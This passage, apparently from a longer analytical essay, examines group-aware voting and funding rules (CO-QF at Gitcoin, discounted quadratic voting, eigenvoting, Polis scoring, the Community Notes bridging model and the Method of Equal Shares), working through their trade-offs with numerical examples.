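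The grantee who received the reply about single-project donors had ranked fifth by donations and 13th by number of donors in that round, but 28th by subsidy. CO-QF only partly explained the low subsidy. Only nine of the project's donations, worth about $150, had passed the identity and minimum-donation checks, and four of those nine came from people who gave to no other project. Project owners who see only the final subsidy can easily blame the formula for a reduction caused by the eligibility rules.

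### Funding rounds in 2026

By October 2025, QF was one of six methods that Gitcoin's organisers could choose from. Early in 2026, Gitcoin's chief of staff, Mathilda DV.eth, proposed in *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative* to replace the large rounds held once or twice a year with monthly campaigns on narrower subjects. In her budget report for the first quarter, *Gitcoin DAO* (2026), she confirmed that Gitcoin was closing the old programme and would aim for one-to-one matching in the new one. By the middle of the year, Gitcoin was building a consumer product to steer people towards local businesses and activities. In her next report, she said the funding programme would continue but move from Ethereum software towards local jobs, mutual aid and physical spaces.

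In his retrospective, Owocki describes a collapse in the market for funding public goods as investors moved their money to AI. CO-QF is not blamed in any of these documents. Owocki lists Giveth, Octant and Artizen as platforms that now use QF or related methods. Giveth names CO-QF as the matching rule in its guide for projects. In May 2026 it announced the results of a QF round on Ethereum security with a record pool of 637 ETH (EtherWorld, 2026). Miller has offered organisations free help with CO-QF, which he concedes is harder to work with than QF. In *Want COCM support?* he also invited them to try it for decisions that don't involve donations.

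## Group discounts applied to voting

Organisers can use CO-QF for a decision that involves no donations by taking the square root of the funding it would give. A QV voter who spends v credits on an option casts √v votes for it, so the option's total is √v₁ + √v₂ + … + √vₙ. If the credits were dollars, QF would give the option funding F equal to the square of this sum, so the QV total is √F. Miller and colleagues propose keeping the square root and replacing F with the funding that a discounted formula would give.

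If everyone belongs to exactly one group, the resulting rule adds up the credits each group spends on an option, takes the square root of each group's total, and adds the roots. The table shows the results for the town with three groups, where each supporter spends one credit.

| Proposal | Credits from A, B and C | QV total | Discounted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60, 0, 0 | 60 | 7.75 |
| Y | 31, 16, 6 | 53 | 12.02 |
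| Y without C's support | 37, 16, 0 | 53 | 10.08 |
| A rival that all of B and C support | 0, 30, 10 | 40 | 8.64 |

Y beats X, and so does the rival with only 40 supporters. But C alone would still lose to A, 3.16 to 7.75. A unanimous group contributes exactly its Penrose weight. If a group is divided, it contributes to both sides, whereas a delegate would cast its whole block of votes for the majority's choice.

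When groups overlap, the score is the square root of the sum of direct credits and the CO-QF subsidy. With one credit each, Abdu, Shou and Belle would together score 2.48, compared with 3 under QV. Gitcoin could infer its groups from donations to other projects, but a ballot with a single question provides no such data, so organisers need another source for people's group memberships.

### Votes against and rival options

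Nobody can donate minus ten dollars, so the funding formulas have no equivalent of a vote against. Miller and colleagues' voting formula doesn't include one either. Organisers could score the two sides separately and compare the results, or they could subtract the votes against within each group before taking the root. These methods can give opposite results, as in this vote in the town:

| Group | For | Against | Scored separately | Subtracted first |
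|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 25 | +0.92 | +3.16 |
| B | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 8 | −1.41 | −2.45 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | −0.50 | +0.71 |

Subtracting first seems better because a divided group shows less sign of acting as a bloc than a unanimous one, so it should get a smaller discount. Separate scoring gives it a larger discount, leaving A with only 9% of its ten-vote margin, compared with 13% of its margin if all 60 members had voted the same way.

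A discount also has more drastic effects when options compete in a vote, because an option that narrowly loses usually gets nothing, while a funding round can give a project slightly less money. In an example from Lexicon, three colleagues each spend 4 credits on Option 1 and 1 credit on Option 2. Two other people, who have no ties to anyone, each spend 2 credits on Option 2. Option 1 wins under QV by 6 to 5.83, but Option 2 wins under the discounted rule by 4.56 to 3.46.

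The colleagues lose only because they also gave some support to Option 2. If they had kept the three credits they spent on it, Option 1 would have won by 3.46 to 2.83. Lexicon describes this result as punishing collusion, but the same ballots could come from three people who never discussed the vote and honestly reported their second choice.

### Supporters no longer add equal weight

When everyone spends one credit under QV, each new supporter adds one vote. Under the discounted rule, X's 60th supporter from A adds only 0.06 to X's score, while a first supporter from C would add 1. An extra supporter never lowers an option's score, but the amount they add depends on who already supports it.

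This changes how much people have reason to spend when they can choose. Suppose again that a voter would gain u if her side won, and that each extra vote raises its chance of winning by p. Under QV, she casts pu/2 votes. Under the discounted rule, if her group has already spent V credits, one more credit from any member raises the group's score by about 1/(2√V). A selfish member therefore stops spending once √V reaches pu/2. The member with the most at stake stops last, so the group gets the same score as that member would alone under QV. For example, a group of sixty people with equal stakes gets the score that any one of them would get alone.

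If the members fully share one another's concerns, each acts as if the group's total stake were their own. The discounted score then reflects that total correctly, while plain QV would count it sixty times.

### When shallow support beats a strong stake

In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) presented QV as a way to give more weight to people with stronger interests, which majority rule fails to do. A group discount can prevent QV from giving them that extra weight.

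Suppose a town can afford either a flood wall or a fountain. Twenty people live in the district that floods, and each spends 9 credits on the wall. Sixteen people from sixteen different groups would like a fountain, and each spends 1 credit on it.

| Option | Supporters | Credits | QV total | Discounted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood wall | 20 | 180 | 60 | 13.4 |
| Fountain | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

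The fountain wins with fewer supporters and less than a tenth of the credits. If each person voted in proportion to their own stake, this is the wrong result, because the wall would do almost four times as much good. The residents share a district, but each would lose a separate home.

The result could be right if the residents were mostly voting for one another's sake. If each gave every other resident's losses at least 15% of the weight of their own, the 60 votes would count the same losses so many times that the fountain would be worth more than the actual losses. The result could also be right if one organiser had told all twenty how to vote and few of them cared. The ballots look the same in every case, as they did with the villagers and the polluting plant.

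The more groups there are, the further a discount can override strong stakes. To beat an option that only one group supports, an option with broad support needs more than 1/G as many credits, where G is the number of groups. This is more than a third with the town's original three groups, while about 6% can be enough with sixteen.

### Eigenvoting

The voting chapter of *Plurality* suggests a rule that wouldn't need a fixed list of groups. *Eigenvoting* would identify the independent factors behind people's votes, treat these factors as the "real" voters, and apply square-root weights to them. The book doesn't give a formula. A standard statistical method for finding such factors would work like this:

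1. Record how everyone voted on many past questions.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of voters.
3. Find the eigenvectors of the resulting table. Each describes a pattern of people voting with or against one another, and a number called its *eigenvalue* measures how much of the variation in votes the pattern accounts for.
4. Give each pattern a weight equal to the square root of its eigenvalue.

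(The book calls the factors themselves "eigenvalues", but strictly they are the eigenvectors.)

If each of the town's three groups always voted as a bloc, and the blocs' votes were unrelated to one another, the eigenvalues would be 60, 30 and 10. Their square roots are the Penrose weights, 7.75, 5.48 and 3.16. If A later split into two unrelated blocs of 30, each would get a weight of 5.48 without a constitutional amendment. The method could also account for partial correlations, which a list of groups ignores.

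*Plurality* suggests that this could become an adaptive version of consociationalism, without the rigidity of fixed power-sharing. The claim that it would be flexible is reasonable, but the claim that it would share power is much weaker. Suppose B and C discover common interests and start voting together on everything. The analysis would merge them into one factor with an eigenvalue of 40 and a weight of 6.32. Before the merger, they could outvote A by 8.64 to 7.75. Afterwards they would lose by 7.75 to 6.32, because their prolonged cooperation reduced their combined weight.

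A permanent minority fares even worse. If A and B always vote on opposite sides, their votes are perfectly negatively correlated, and the analysis yields a single factor with an eigenvalue of 90, with A's position at one end and B's at the other. B therefore doesn't count as an independent voter under eigenvoting, and if headcount decides which end of the factor prevails, A wins every time. Power-sharing constitutions, which exist largely for such conflicts, give the smaller side a veto or a guaranteed office, but eigenvoting provides neither.

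The book defends discounting support from old allies as a way to encourage new coalitions across existing divides, so that the same people don't keep winning or keep losing. This might work where voters have several interests that cut across one another. But it would also give people a reason to vote erratically on questions they don't care about, so that they look independent when an important one comes up.

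Several parts of the proposal are unspecified:

- **The data:** the book mentions both social connections and statistical factors, and these could produce very different groups.
- **The current ballot:** a factor isn't a person, so the rule needs some way to turn individual votes on a new question into votes by factors.
- **The number of factors:** if the town had voted on only ten past questions, the method above could find at most nine, even if all 100 residents had judged separately.
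- **Updating:** frequent changes would track new divisions but make it hard for people to know how much their votes will count.

The book also compares the process to PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. The comparison is loose, because PageRank raises the score of pages with many important connections, while eigenvoting is supposed to reduce the combined weight of connected people.

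### Trials of discounted voting

In *Plurality in Practice*, Busch and McDowell wrote that few experiments had validated alternatives to QV that take identity into account, and they planned to test some of these alternatives in the field. Both worked on Lexicon's voting tool, which uses the first version of COCM.

The clearest trial took place in 2024 at Summer of Protocols, a research programme. According to its *Democracy Lab* announcement, 34 people distributed 982 "hearts", the tool's voting credits, among 20 projects seeking further grants. All 20 were due to receive more money. The announcement gives neither the scores nor the ranking that plain QV would have produced. Organisers could easily calculate both from the same ballots, which would at least show how often the discount changes the order.

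Lexicon also planned a larger vote for researchers who study how people profit from choosing the order of transactions on a blockchain. The researchers would meet in Berlin in late May 2024 and allocate 100,000 ARB, a cryptocurrency. More than 70 people had applied by mid-April, according to thewanderingeditor, in *PL*, a series of progress reports by Lexicon's founder. *Thank ARB monthly update* (2024) listed the programme as in progress in May, and the final impact report from the funder, Plurality Labs, gives no result for the vote. Plurality Labs' *MEV (Miner Extractable Value) Research* says an earlier proof of concept at Zuzalu, a temporary community of technologists, "worked", but gives no figures.

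The progress reports reveal some practical problems. The developers found and fixed an error in the original voting model. Participants entered their own affiliations, so they could avoid the discount by leaving one out. If the three colleagues in Lexicon's example did this, Option 1 would win again. Organisers could also choose which kinds of affiliation counted in each vote. The results page showed which groups had supported each option, which can reveal how a person voted if no other voter shares their affiliation.

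The first COCM is also sensitive to units when used for voting. In Lexicon's example with two overlapping groups, the discount lowers the score by 29% if each person spends 4 credits and by 41% if each spends 400. Organisers could therefore change the ranking just by giving voters larger budgets.

Plurality Network, a group of volunteers, built a similar tool that gives each option a "plurality score". It starts with QV and discounts votes from people who share a workplace or a political ideology, with the ideologies taken from the computer game *Civilization VI*. The volunteers call this a playful first step and suggest using it to set conference agendas or choose questions for discussion. They report no trial results.

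The contributors to *Plurality* governed the book itself by a different method, in which they voted on a decision while also predicting its outcome, and were rewarded for correct predictions. The voting chapter mentions no group discount in this system. It also says that RadicalxChange's internal voting uses a system related to quadratic liquid democracy, in which people can delegate their votes and a delegate's weight grows more slowly than the number of votes they hold. This resembles a group discount for people who choose the same delegate, but they could avoid it by voting directly.

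### Public uses of plain quadratic voting

No public election has used a group discount. The better-known public uses of "plural voting" were plain QV.

In Colorado, Democratic legislators began using QV in 2019 to decide which spending bills to prioritise. The year before, each had cast 15 votes for 15 bills, which produced what Representative Chris Hansen called a "big blob" of bills with similar totals. RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature* reports that QV gave a much clearer order of priorities. The polls were advisory, and leaders sometimes funded bills that had ranked low. Similar polls continued until 2023. In January 2024, a Denver judge ruled that the anonymous voting broke the state's open-meetings law.

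According to RadicalxChange, Taiwan has used QV since 2019 to help citizens choose their favourite projects in its Presidential Hackathon. The hackathon is a contest between teams, not an election for public office.

A 2023 poll in New York City came closer to a public election. Council member Kristin Richardson Jordan invited all eligible residents of her Harlem district to vote on a capital budget of $1 million, and organisers checked registrations against the voter rolls. The whole sum went to the most popular project, an affordable housing development. RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting for Participatory Budgeting in NYC* reports that about 18% of participants didn't use all their credits, which the organisation took as a sign that voters needed more explanation. A group discount would be even harder to explain, because voters would also need to know how their neighbours' choices affected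 the weight of their own votes.

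## Agreement across groups inferred from opinions

When people vote on many statements, their votes show who usually agrees with whom, so a rule can infer groups from the votes. Gitcoin similarly inferred groups from donations, but used them to discount support. *Bridging* rules instead raise an option's score when people who usually disagree both approve it. The best known are the score used by the consultation tool Polis and the formula Community Notes uses to decide which user-written corrections appear under posts on the social network X.

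These rules restore a form of anonymity. Because they infer groups from votes, two people who swap all their answers also swap groups, and in principle every score stays the same. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) makes this anonymity one of its basic requirements for a measure of bridging. A person's ethnicity or address affects the scores only through their opinions, but the resulting groups may not match any group whose members would recognise one another.

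### How Polis scores a statement

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the method behind the tool they built. An organiser poses an open question and supplies a few statements to start the conversation. The process then works like this:

1. Participants see one short statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit statements for others to vote on.
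2. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agree counts as 1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. If someone hasn't seen a statement, the software fills the gap with that statement's average. It leaves out people who have cast fewer than seven votes.
3. A method called principal components analysis reduces the table to two dimensions. It finds the two patterns that account for most of the differences between voters, which are eigenvectors like those in eigenvoting, and gives each person a position on both. The result is a map on which people who vote alike are close together.
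4. A clustering method called k-means divides the people on the map into groups, so that each person is nearest to the centre of their own group. The software tries two, three, four and five groups and chooses the number that separates people best.
5. For each statement, the software estimates the chance that a random member of each group would agree, and multiplies these estimates together.

The final product is the *group-informed consensus* score. The estimate for each group is

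(agreements + 1)/(votes + 2),

which equals one half when nobody has voted. Suppose Polis identifies groups A, B and C in the town, and everyone votes agree or disagree on every proposal. X scores 61/62 × 1/32 × 1/12, or about 0.003. Y scores 32/62 × 17/32 × 7/12, or about 0.16.

| Statement | Agree in A (of 60) | Agree in B (of 30) | Agree in C (of 10) | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
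| X | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0.003 |
| Y | 31 | 16 | 6 | 53 | 0.16 |
| Y without C's support | 37 | 16 | 0 | 53 | 0.03 |
| Z, which only C opposes | 60 | 30 | 0 | 90 | 0.08 |
| Support from 70% of each group | 42 | 21 | 7 | 70 | 0.32 |

Ten opponents are enough to give Z a low score. Z has 90 supporters but scores half as much as Y, which has 53. It also scores less than a statement that nobody has voted on, which starts at ½ × ½ × ½ = 0.125. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, intends the score to work this way so that large groups can't outvote a small one.

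This is weaker than a veto, since Z can still outrank less popular statements. If one member of C came to support Z, its score would double, whereas losing one supporter in A would lower it by less than 2%. This makes the risk of tokenism greater than under a simple average of approval rates, which the same convert would raise only from 67% to 70%.

When groups differ in size, multiplying their approval rates can favour a statement that most of the larger group doesn't support over one that most of each group supports. In an example from Blair and colleagues, a population of 100 has one group of 70 and another of 30, and a statement has 60 supporters. If 60% of each group supports it, the product of the approval rates is 0.36. If 30 supporters come from each group, the product is 0.43. Remesh, another consultation platform, uses the lowest approval rate in any group, which favours the first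 case by 60% to 43%.

### Polis in Taiwan and at Anthropic

In 2015, Taiwanese civic technologists used Polis in vTaiwan, a public consultation process, to ask how the country should regulate Uber. They invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and advertised on Facebook to reach a wider public. According to Small and colleagues, nearly 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them submitted almost 200 statements. Moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. After the software dropped people who had cast too few votes, 98 statements and 1,238 participants remained.

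The participants formed two groups, one for Uber and one against it. This division accounted for 22% of the variation in votes. The next most important pattern, which seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation, accounted for only 6%. Both groups still supported fair regulation and compulsory liability insurance for drivers. Uber's opponents tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners, but accepted that taxi services could improve.

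These results had no legal force. Face-to-face talks followed the online stage, and officials and legislators then decided what to do. Small and his co-authors write that Polis has directly affected legislation, but they also quote a British report in which the main difficulty was turning such opinions into policy. Uber suspended its service in Taiwan in February 2017, after the government raised the fines for unlicensed transport, and returned that April with licensed rental cars. This outcome fits the agreement on regulation and insurance, but the authorities had begun fining Uber before the consultation, so it is hard to say how much the consultation changed.

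In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to ask about 1,000 US adults what principles a language model should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) explains that the organisers ranked statements by their scores across two opinion groups, merged similar ones by hand, and kept the highest-ranked statements up to a limit of 95 distinct ideas. An experimental model that Anthropic trained on the resulting principles showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own list, and had similar abilities. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the list it used for its public Claude 3 models. As in Taiwan, the organisation with the power to decide chose how much of the result to adopt.

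### How Community Notes scores a note

Contributors to Community Notes write short corrections to posts and rate one another's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (½) or not helpful (0). The programme's original name was Birdwatch. *Birdwatch* (2022) sets out the model that still forms the core of the system:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is a general term for all ratings.
- iᵤ is the rater's term, which is higher for people who rate most notes as helpful.
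- iₙ is the note's own term.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, as positions on a single axis. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

X infers raters' positions from how they rate notes, without asking about their politics. Its software finds the numbers that best fit all the ratings at once, so raters who judge notes alike end up with similar positions.

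X shows a note only if the note's own term is high, which requires more support than its viewpoint can explain. For example, suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and there are two camps at positions 1 and −1. Two notes each have 90 raters from the first camp and 10 from the second. Ignoring some adjustments, the model gives these results:

| | First camp's average rating | Second camp's average rating | Average of all ratings | Note's own term | Note's viewpoint |
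|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Second note | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0 |

The first note has the higher average only because most of its raters come from the camp that likes it. The model attributes this support to viewpoint. A note's own term is the rating it would get from someone halfway between the camps, minus μ. In this example, that rating is the average of the two camps' ratings, however many raters each camp has. In this respect, Community Notes is closer to averaging approval rates across groups than to multiplying them, as Polis does.

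According to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, the note's own term must currently be at least 0.40, as in 2022, and its viewpoint must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Other conditions include a minimum margin of helpful over unhelpful ratings. In the example, the second note meets both thresholds and the first meets neither. A note's status can change for two weeks after it is written.

The adjustments left out of the example make it harder for a note with few ratings to appear. To avoid reading too much into a few ratings, the software adds a penalty for large values when it fits the model. The penalty on a note's own term is five times as heavy as the penalty on its viewpoint, so the model tends to attribute support to viewpoint when it can. According to Laprevotte, the effect is like adding about nine ratings that give the note no support. With k real ratings, the average support that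 viewpoint and the other terms don't explain must be at least

0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k).

This is 0.76 with ten ratings and 0.44 with a hundred. The second note in the example, at 0.45, would need 72 ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that failed to qualify only because their own term was too low, and estimated that a third of them would qualify if they received enough further ratings like those they already had. But 44% of the notes in this third that were at least 180 days old received no more ratings that counted after their first day.

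The penalties can also lower a note's own term when another person who shares its viewpoint rates it helpful, because that rating strengthens the evidence that the note appeals to one side. This cannot happen under majority rule, where gaining a supporter never counts against an option.

### How many notes appear, and how quickly

Earlier research cited by Laprevotte found that about 9% of proposed notes ever appear, on average 26 hours after the post. Meta adopted X's algorithm in 2025 and has reported publishing 6% of proposed notes. Raters are especially scarce in small language communities. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found that X published 7.8% of notes in Greek, compared with 10.9% worldwide. The Greek figure rose to 11.7% after they adjusted for the number of ratings, so the lower rate was due to a shortage of raters rather than harsher treatment by the formula.

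Delays are worst when news moves fast. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, studied widely shared false claims about two hurricanes that struck the United States in 2024. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports that only 10% of the sampled claims received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours.

Since 2025, AI accounts have also been able to write notes, although humans still rate them. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that these accounts wrote 7.4% of notes between September 2025 and March 2026. X showed 18.0% of their notes, compared with 8.9% of those by humans. The AI accounts may choose posts that are easier to correct, so this difference doesn't prove that they write better notes. Writing notes faster does little to fix the shortage of ratings.

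Laprevotte proposes a rule that would publish a note once the evidence for it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for several notes X has already published. These measures include support, opposition and the number of raters on each side. In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule published 75% of the notes that X had shown and 35,945 others. Independent raters judged these additional notes about as helpful as notes that only X's rule published. But for notes that both rules published, the proposed rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours, which is small compared with the usual delay.

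### What notes do to false posts

Two large studies estimate how notes affect sharing. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, matched posts that received a visible note with similar posts that didn't, and compared how their sharing changed. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, compared each noted post with a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes X never showed. This average had followed the same path as the noted post until the note appeared.

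| | Chuai and colleagues | Slaughter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the dataset | 237,180 | 40,078 |
| Period | October 2022 to June 2024 | March to June 2023 |
| Fall in reposts after a note appeared | 61% | 46% |
| Fall in total reposts, including those before the note | 15% | 12% |

Total sharing falls much less because most of it happens before the note appears. In Chuai and colleagues' data, the median note appeared 18 hours after the post, while posts took about six hours on average to get half the reposts they received in their first 36 hours. They estimated that notes would cut total reposts by 52% if they all appeared within two hours. Slaughter and colleagues found a smaller effect on views, which fell by 13.5% after a note and by 5.5% overall.

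Neither study assigned notes at random. Posts that earn a visible note may be more obviously false than posts that don't, and people might have stopped sharing them anyway. But researchers in both studies ran placebo tests and found no such drop where no note had appeared, and their different methods gave broadly similar results. In Chuai and colleagues' study, notes also raised by 94% the odds that authors would delete their posts. However, *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no clear change in what authors posted after being corrected.

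There is less evidence on whether the notes are accurate. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. The result is encouraging, but the study covers only one subject, on which experts mostly agree.

These studies measure the effects of visible notes but do not test whether the bridging rule chooses better notes than a simpler rule would. Some evidence on this comes from 28 February 2022, when bridging replaced a form of majority rule. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compares English-language notes from the eight months before the change and the seven months after it, and attributes a fall in polarisation to the new rule. But Russia had invaded Ukraine four days before the change, so the subjects of posts and notes shifted at almost the same time.

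### Does cross-group agreement favour bland statements?

Vague statements are the easiest for every group to accept. Almost everyone in the town would agree that its streets should be safe, while a plan to close one of them to cars would inconvenience some residents. If 90% of each of the town's three groups supports the first statement and 60% supports the second, multiplying the approval rates gives scores of 0.73 and 0.22. The vague statement has one and a half times as much support but scores more than three times as high.

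Polis has features that make this worse. A vote doesn't record how much someone cares, which Small and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The software also shows people some statements more often than others. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, calculates that a statement with ten agreements and no disagreements gets 121 times the priority of one with ten disagreements and no agreements, if they are otherwise alike. A new statement that annoys its first few readers may therefore never reach the people who would have supported it. (Polis used this ordering from 2018, apart from a period in 2025 and 2026 when a software error switched it off.)

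The makers of Polis reply that the statements with broad support in the Uber consultation were nuanced. They think a fixed questionnaire would have missed much of what participants had in common, because Polis let people reword a divisive claim until the other side accepted it. The demand for liability insurance supports their case, since it was specific and would cost drivers or companies money. But the widely supported statements also included general ones about the importance of safety, which gave officials little guidance.

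Gelauff describes a randomised trial from 2024 that tested whether people felt represented by such results. Participants saw either a summary from Polis or summaries produced in other ways. They felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory than by the one from Polis. This finding fits the worry that common ground leaves out what people care about most, though other differences between the summaries might explain it.

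Blandness is less of a problem when organisers use the scores only to set an agenda. Polis also reports the statements that divide the groups, so negotiators can see where the groups agree and where they still disagree. If organisers instead adopt the top-scoring statements as a final decision, they will probably leave out the hardest choices. Blandness is also less of a problem for Community Notes, because a note has to correct a particular post and a vague one is unlikely to seem helpful.

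### When one side is right

A correct statement can fail to win agreement across groups because one group believes something false. Suppose that in the two-camp example, the first camp gives a note an average rating of 1 and the second gives it 0.2. The note's own term is 0.3, which is too low for X to show it. The ratings would be the same whether the second camp had spotted an error in the note or was rejecting an accurate correction of a claim it likes.

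*Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) analysed 1.9 million notes with 135 million ratings, and data on political ideology in 13 countries. It found that the formula identifies the main political division in each country and selects notes with support from both sides. For the same reason, the formula leaves polarising posts without visible notes more often than other posts. This happened with notes about elections in the United States, Britain, France and Germany in 2024 and 2025. Notes about elections might also be worse on average, so the gap doesn't measure how many good notes X failed to show.

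Organised opposition can also remove a note after it appears. In one case reported by Columbia Journalism Review, a note contradicted a post's claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin injections. The note became visible about three hours after the post. The post's author then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later it was no longer shown.

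Defenders can reply that a bridging rule is meant to prevent false corrections, which would damage trust in all the other corrections. Their best argument builds on Ladha's result about groups that err in opposite directions. A note that two such groups both find helpful is unlikely to contain the typical mistake of either group. The high accuracy of the vaccine notes is consistent with this.

But disagreement between rivals is only weak evidence that a note is wrong, even though their agreement is good evidence that it is right. Withholding a note can also do harm. Andreou and Sirivianos cite experiments in which warnings on some false headlines made the headlines without warnings look more accurate. Readers who learn to rely on notes may likewise think a false post is more accurate because it lacks one. A bridging rule is therefore better at blocking bad notes than at getting good ones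 published, and it should not be the only protection against falsehoods that one side has reason to defend.

### Which division the votes reveal

Agreement between groups depends on how the software divides people into groups. Suppose group C votes like group A on almost every statement, but its ten members live in the only street without a water main. Proposal Z would spend the money for the main on something else. On the Polis map, C's members would probably appear among A's, and the software might report just two groups.

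| | Score of Y | Score of Z |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C are separate groups | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| The software places C's members in A's group | 0.28 | 0.82 |

Z now easily beats Y, although nobody has changed a vote. The score protects a minority only if its members differ from everyone else on enough questions to form their own cluster.

Polis also never reports fewer than two groups, so it reports a division even in a community without one. Gelauff studied 119 conversations and found that about three quarters of those with a recorded number of groups had two. When he recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 conversations, he got a different number in 42. He couldn't reproduce the groups' membership at all. Polis updates its map continuously, starting each calculation from the previous result, and the public data include only the final state. The groups may therefore depend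 on the order in which people voted, which would break the anonymity that such a rule has in principle.

Community Notes models disagreement among raters along a single axis. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model with two axes, using 212.9 million ratings. The first axis separated left from right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. Adding the second axis improved predictions of ratings held back for testing, while a third added little. Two left-wing raters may disagree deeply about whether to trust official statistics, but their agreement on a note doesn't count as bridging in a model with only a political axis.

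This seems to affect which notes appear. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that caused little disagreement on the second axis, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding a second axis wouldn't automatically change this, because both versions of the model gave the divisive notes a low note-specific term. Some of those notes may be less helpful. X has said it uses one axis to avoid fitting the model to random noise, and expects to add more as the data grow. That reason is weaker now that more than 200 million ratings are available.

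The people who rate most have the greatest influence on where the axis lies. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that a small minority of contributors supplied a disproportionate share of ratings between 2021 and 2025, and that they were considerably more polarised than contributors overall. The model may therefore measure agreement between opposing sides in the disputes that matter most to the most active contributors.

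Blair and colleagues propose to stop relying on a single division. Their method treats every other statement as a possible dividing line between the people who approve it and those who don't, measures how well a statement bridges each line, and averages the results. In one version, the score for statement x against statement y is

4 × (share of people who approve both x and y) × (share who approve x but not y).

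After averaging, a statement's score is proportional to the total disagreement between all pairs of its supporters. Two people's disagreement is the share of statements on which they vote differently, so a pair who usually disagree adds much more to the score than a pair who almost always agree. In tests on French election surveys and a Polis conversation about Seattle's minimum wage, the resulting rankings were more stable than Polis's when votes were missing.

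This method would count the dispute over the water main even if C never formed a cluster. But it would give that dispute very little weight if it appeared in only one statement in a hundred. Each statement has the same weight in the average, so people can make agreement across a dispute count for more by submitting many statements about it.

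## Protecting minorities without naming groups

Unlike Polis, some rules can protect minorities without identifying groups. They treat every ballot alike, as majority rule does, but limit how much of the outcome any set of voters can decide. They work only when the outcome has several parts, such as the seats on a committee or the projects in a city budget.

*Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (Lackner and Skowron, 2022) gives an example in which 100 voters fill three seats, and each voter can approve any number of candidates. Sixty-six voters approve a, b and c, 33 approve only d, and one approves only e. If the three candidates with the most approvals win, a, b and c are elected, and 34 voters get no candidate they approved. Electing a, d and e gives every voter one approved candidate. Electing a, b and d is more proportional, because about two thirds of the voters get two thirds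 of the seats.

### What a group is owed

Suppose n voters choose k equally priced projects, and let Aᵢ be the set of projects that voter i approves. A set S of voters is *ℓ-cohesive* if it is large enough to deserve ℓ of the k projects and its members all approve at least ℓ of the same ones:

|S| ≥ ℓn/k and |⋂ Aᵢ| ≥ ℓ,

where the intersection covers everyone in S. A set of winners W satisfies *extended justified representation* (EJR) if, for every ℓ, every ℓ-cohesive group has at least one member who approves at least ℓ winners, so that |Aᵢ ∩ W| ≥ ℓ. *Justified representation* requires this only for ℓ = 1.

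In the town with three groups, suppose the budget covers ten projects and each group approves only its own ten. Since n/k is 10, group A is large enough for six projects, B for three and C for one. Everyone in a group approves the same projects, so all members get what EJR guarantees to one of them.

The guarantee is weaker when a group's members agree on less. If 60 people share only six projects, EJR guarantees six winners to just one of them. The other 59 are a large enough group to be guaranteed five winners but not six, so one of them must approve at least five. By the same argument, ten people are guaranteed five winners, the next ten are guaranteed four, and so on, until the last nine may get nothing. The guarantees average only 2.6 winners per person.

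Cohesive blocs are also rare in real voting data, so newer versions of EJR cover groups that almost agree, as Boratyn and Stolicki (2026) note in *Allocation Proportionality of OWA-Based Committee Scoring Rules*.

### The Method of Equal Shares

Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron introduced the *Method of Equal Shares* in 2020, and it satisfies EJR. It works like this:

1. Divide the budget equally among the voters as virtual money, which they can spend only on projects they support.
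2. For each project whose supporters have enough money between them, divide the cost among them in proportion to how much each values it. Anyone who can't afford their part pays whatever they have left.
3. Fund the project with the lowest price per unit of value, and deduct the payments.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no remaining project's supporters can pay for it.

If voter i has bᵢ left and values project c at uᵢ(c), the price ρ in step 3 is the number that solves

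cost(c) = Σ min(bᵢ, ρuᵢ(c)).

When voters use approval ballots and all projects cost the same, every approval has the same value, so supporters pay equal amounts if they can. Suppose each project in the town costs $10,000, the budget is $100,000, and each resident gets $1,000.

| Group | Virtual money | Payment per member for each project | Projects under equal shares | Projects under vote counting |
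|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60,000 | $167 | 6 | 10 |
| B | $30,000 | $333 | 3 | 0 |
| C | $10,000 | $1,000 | 1 | 0 |

The rule is anonymous and needs no list of groups.

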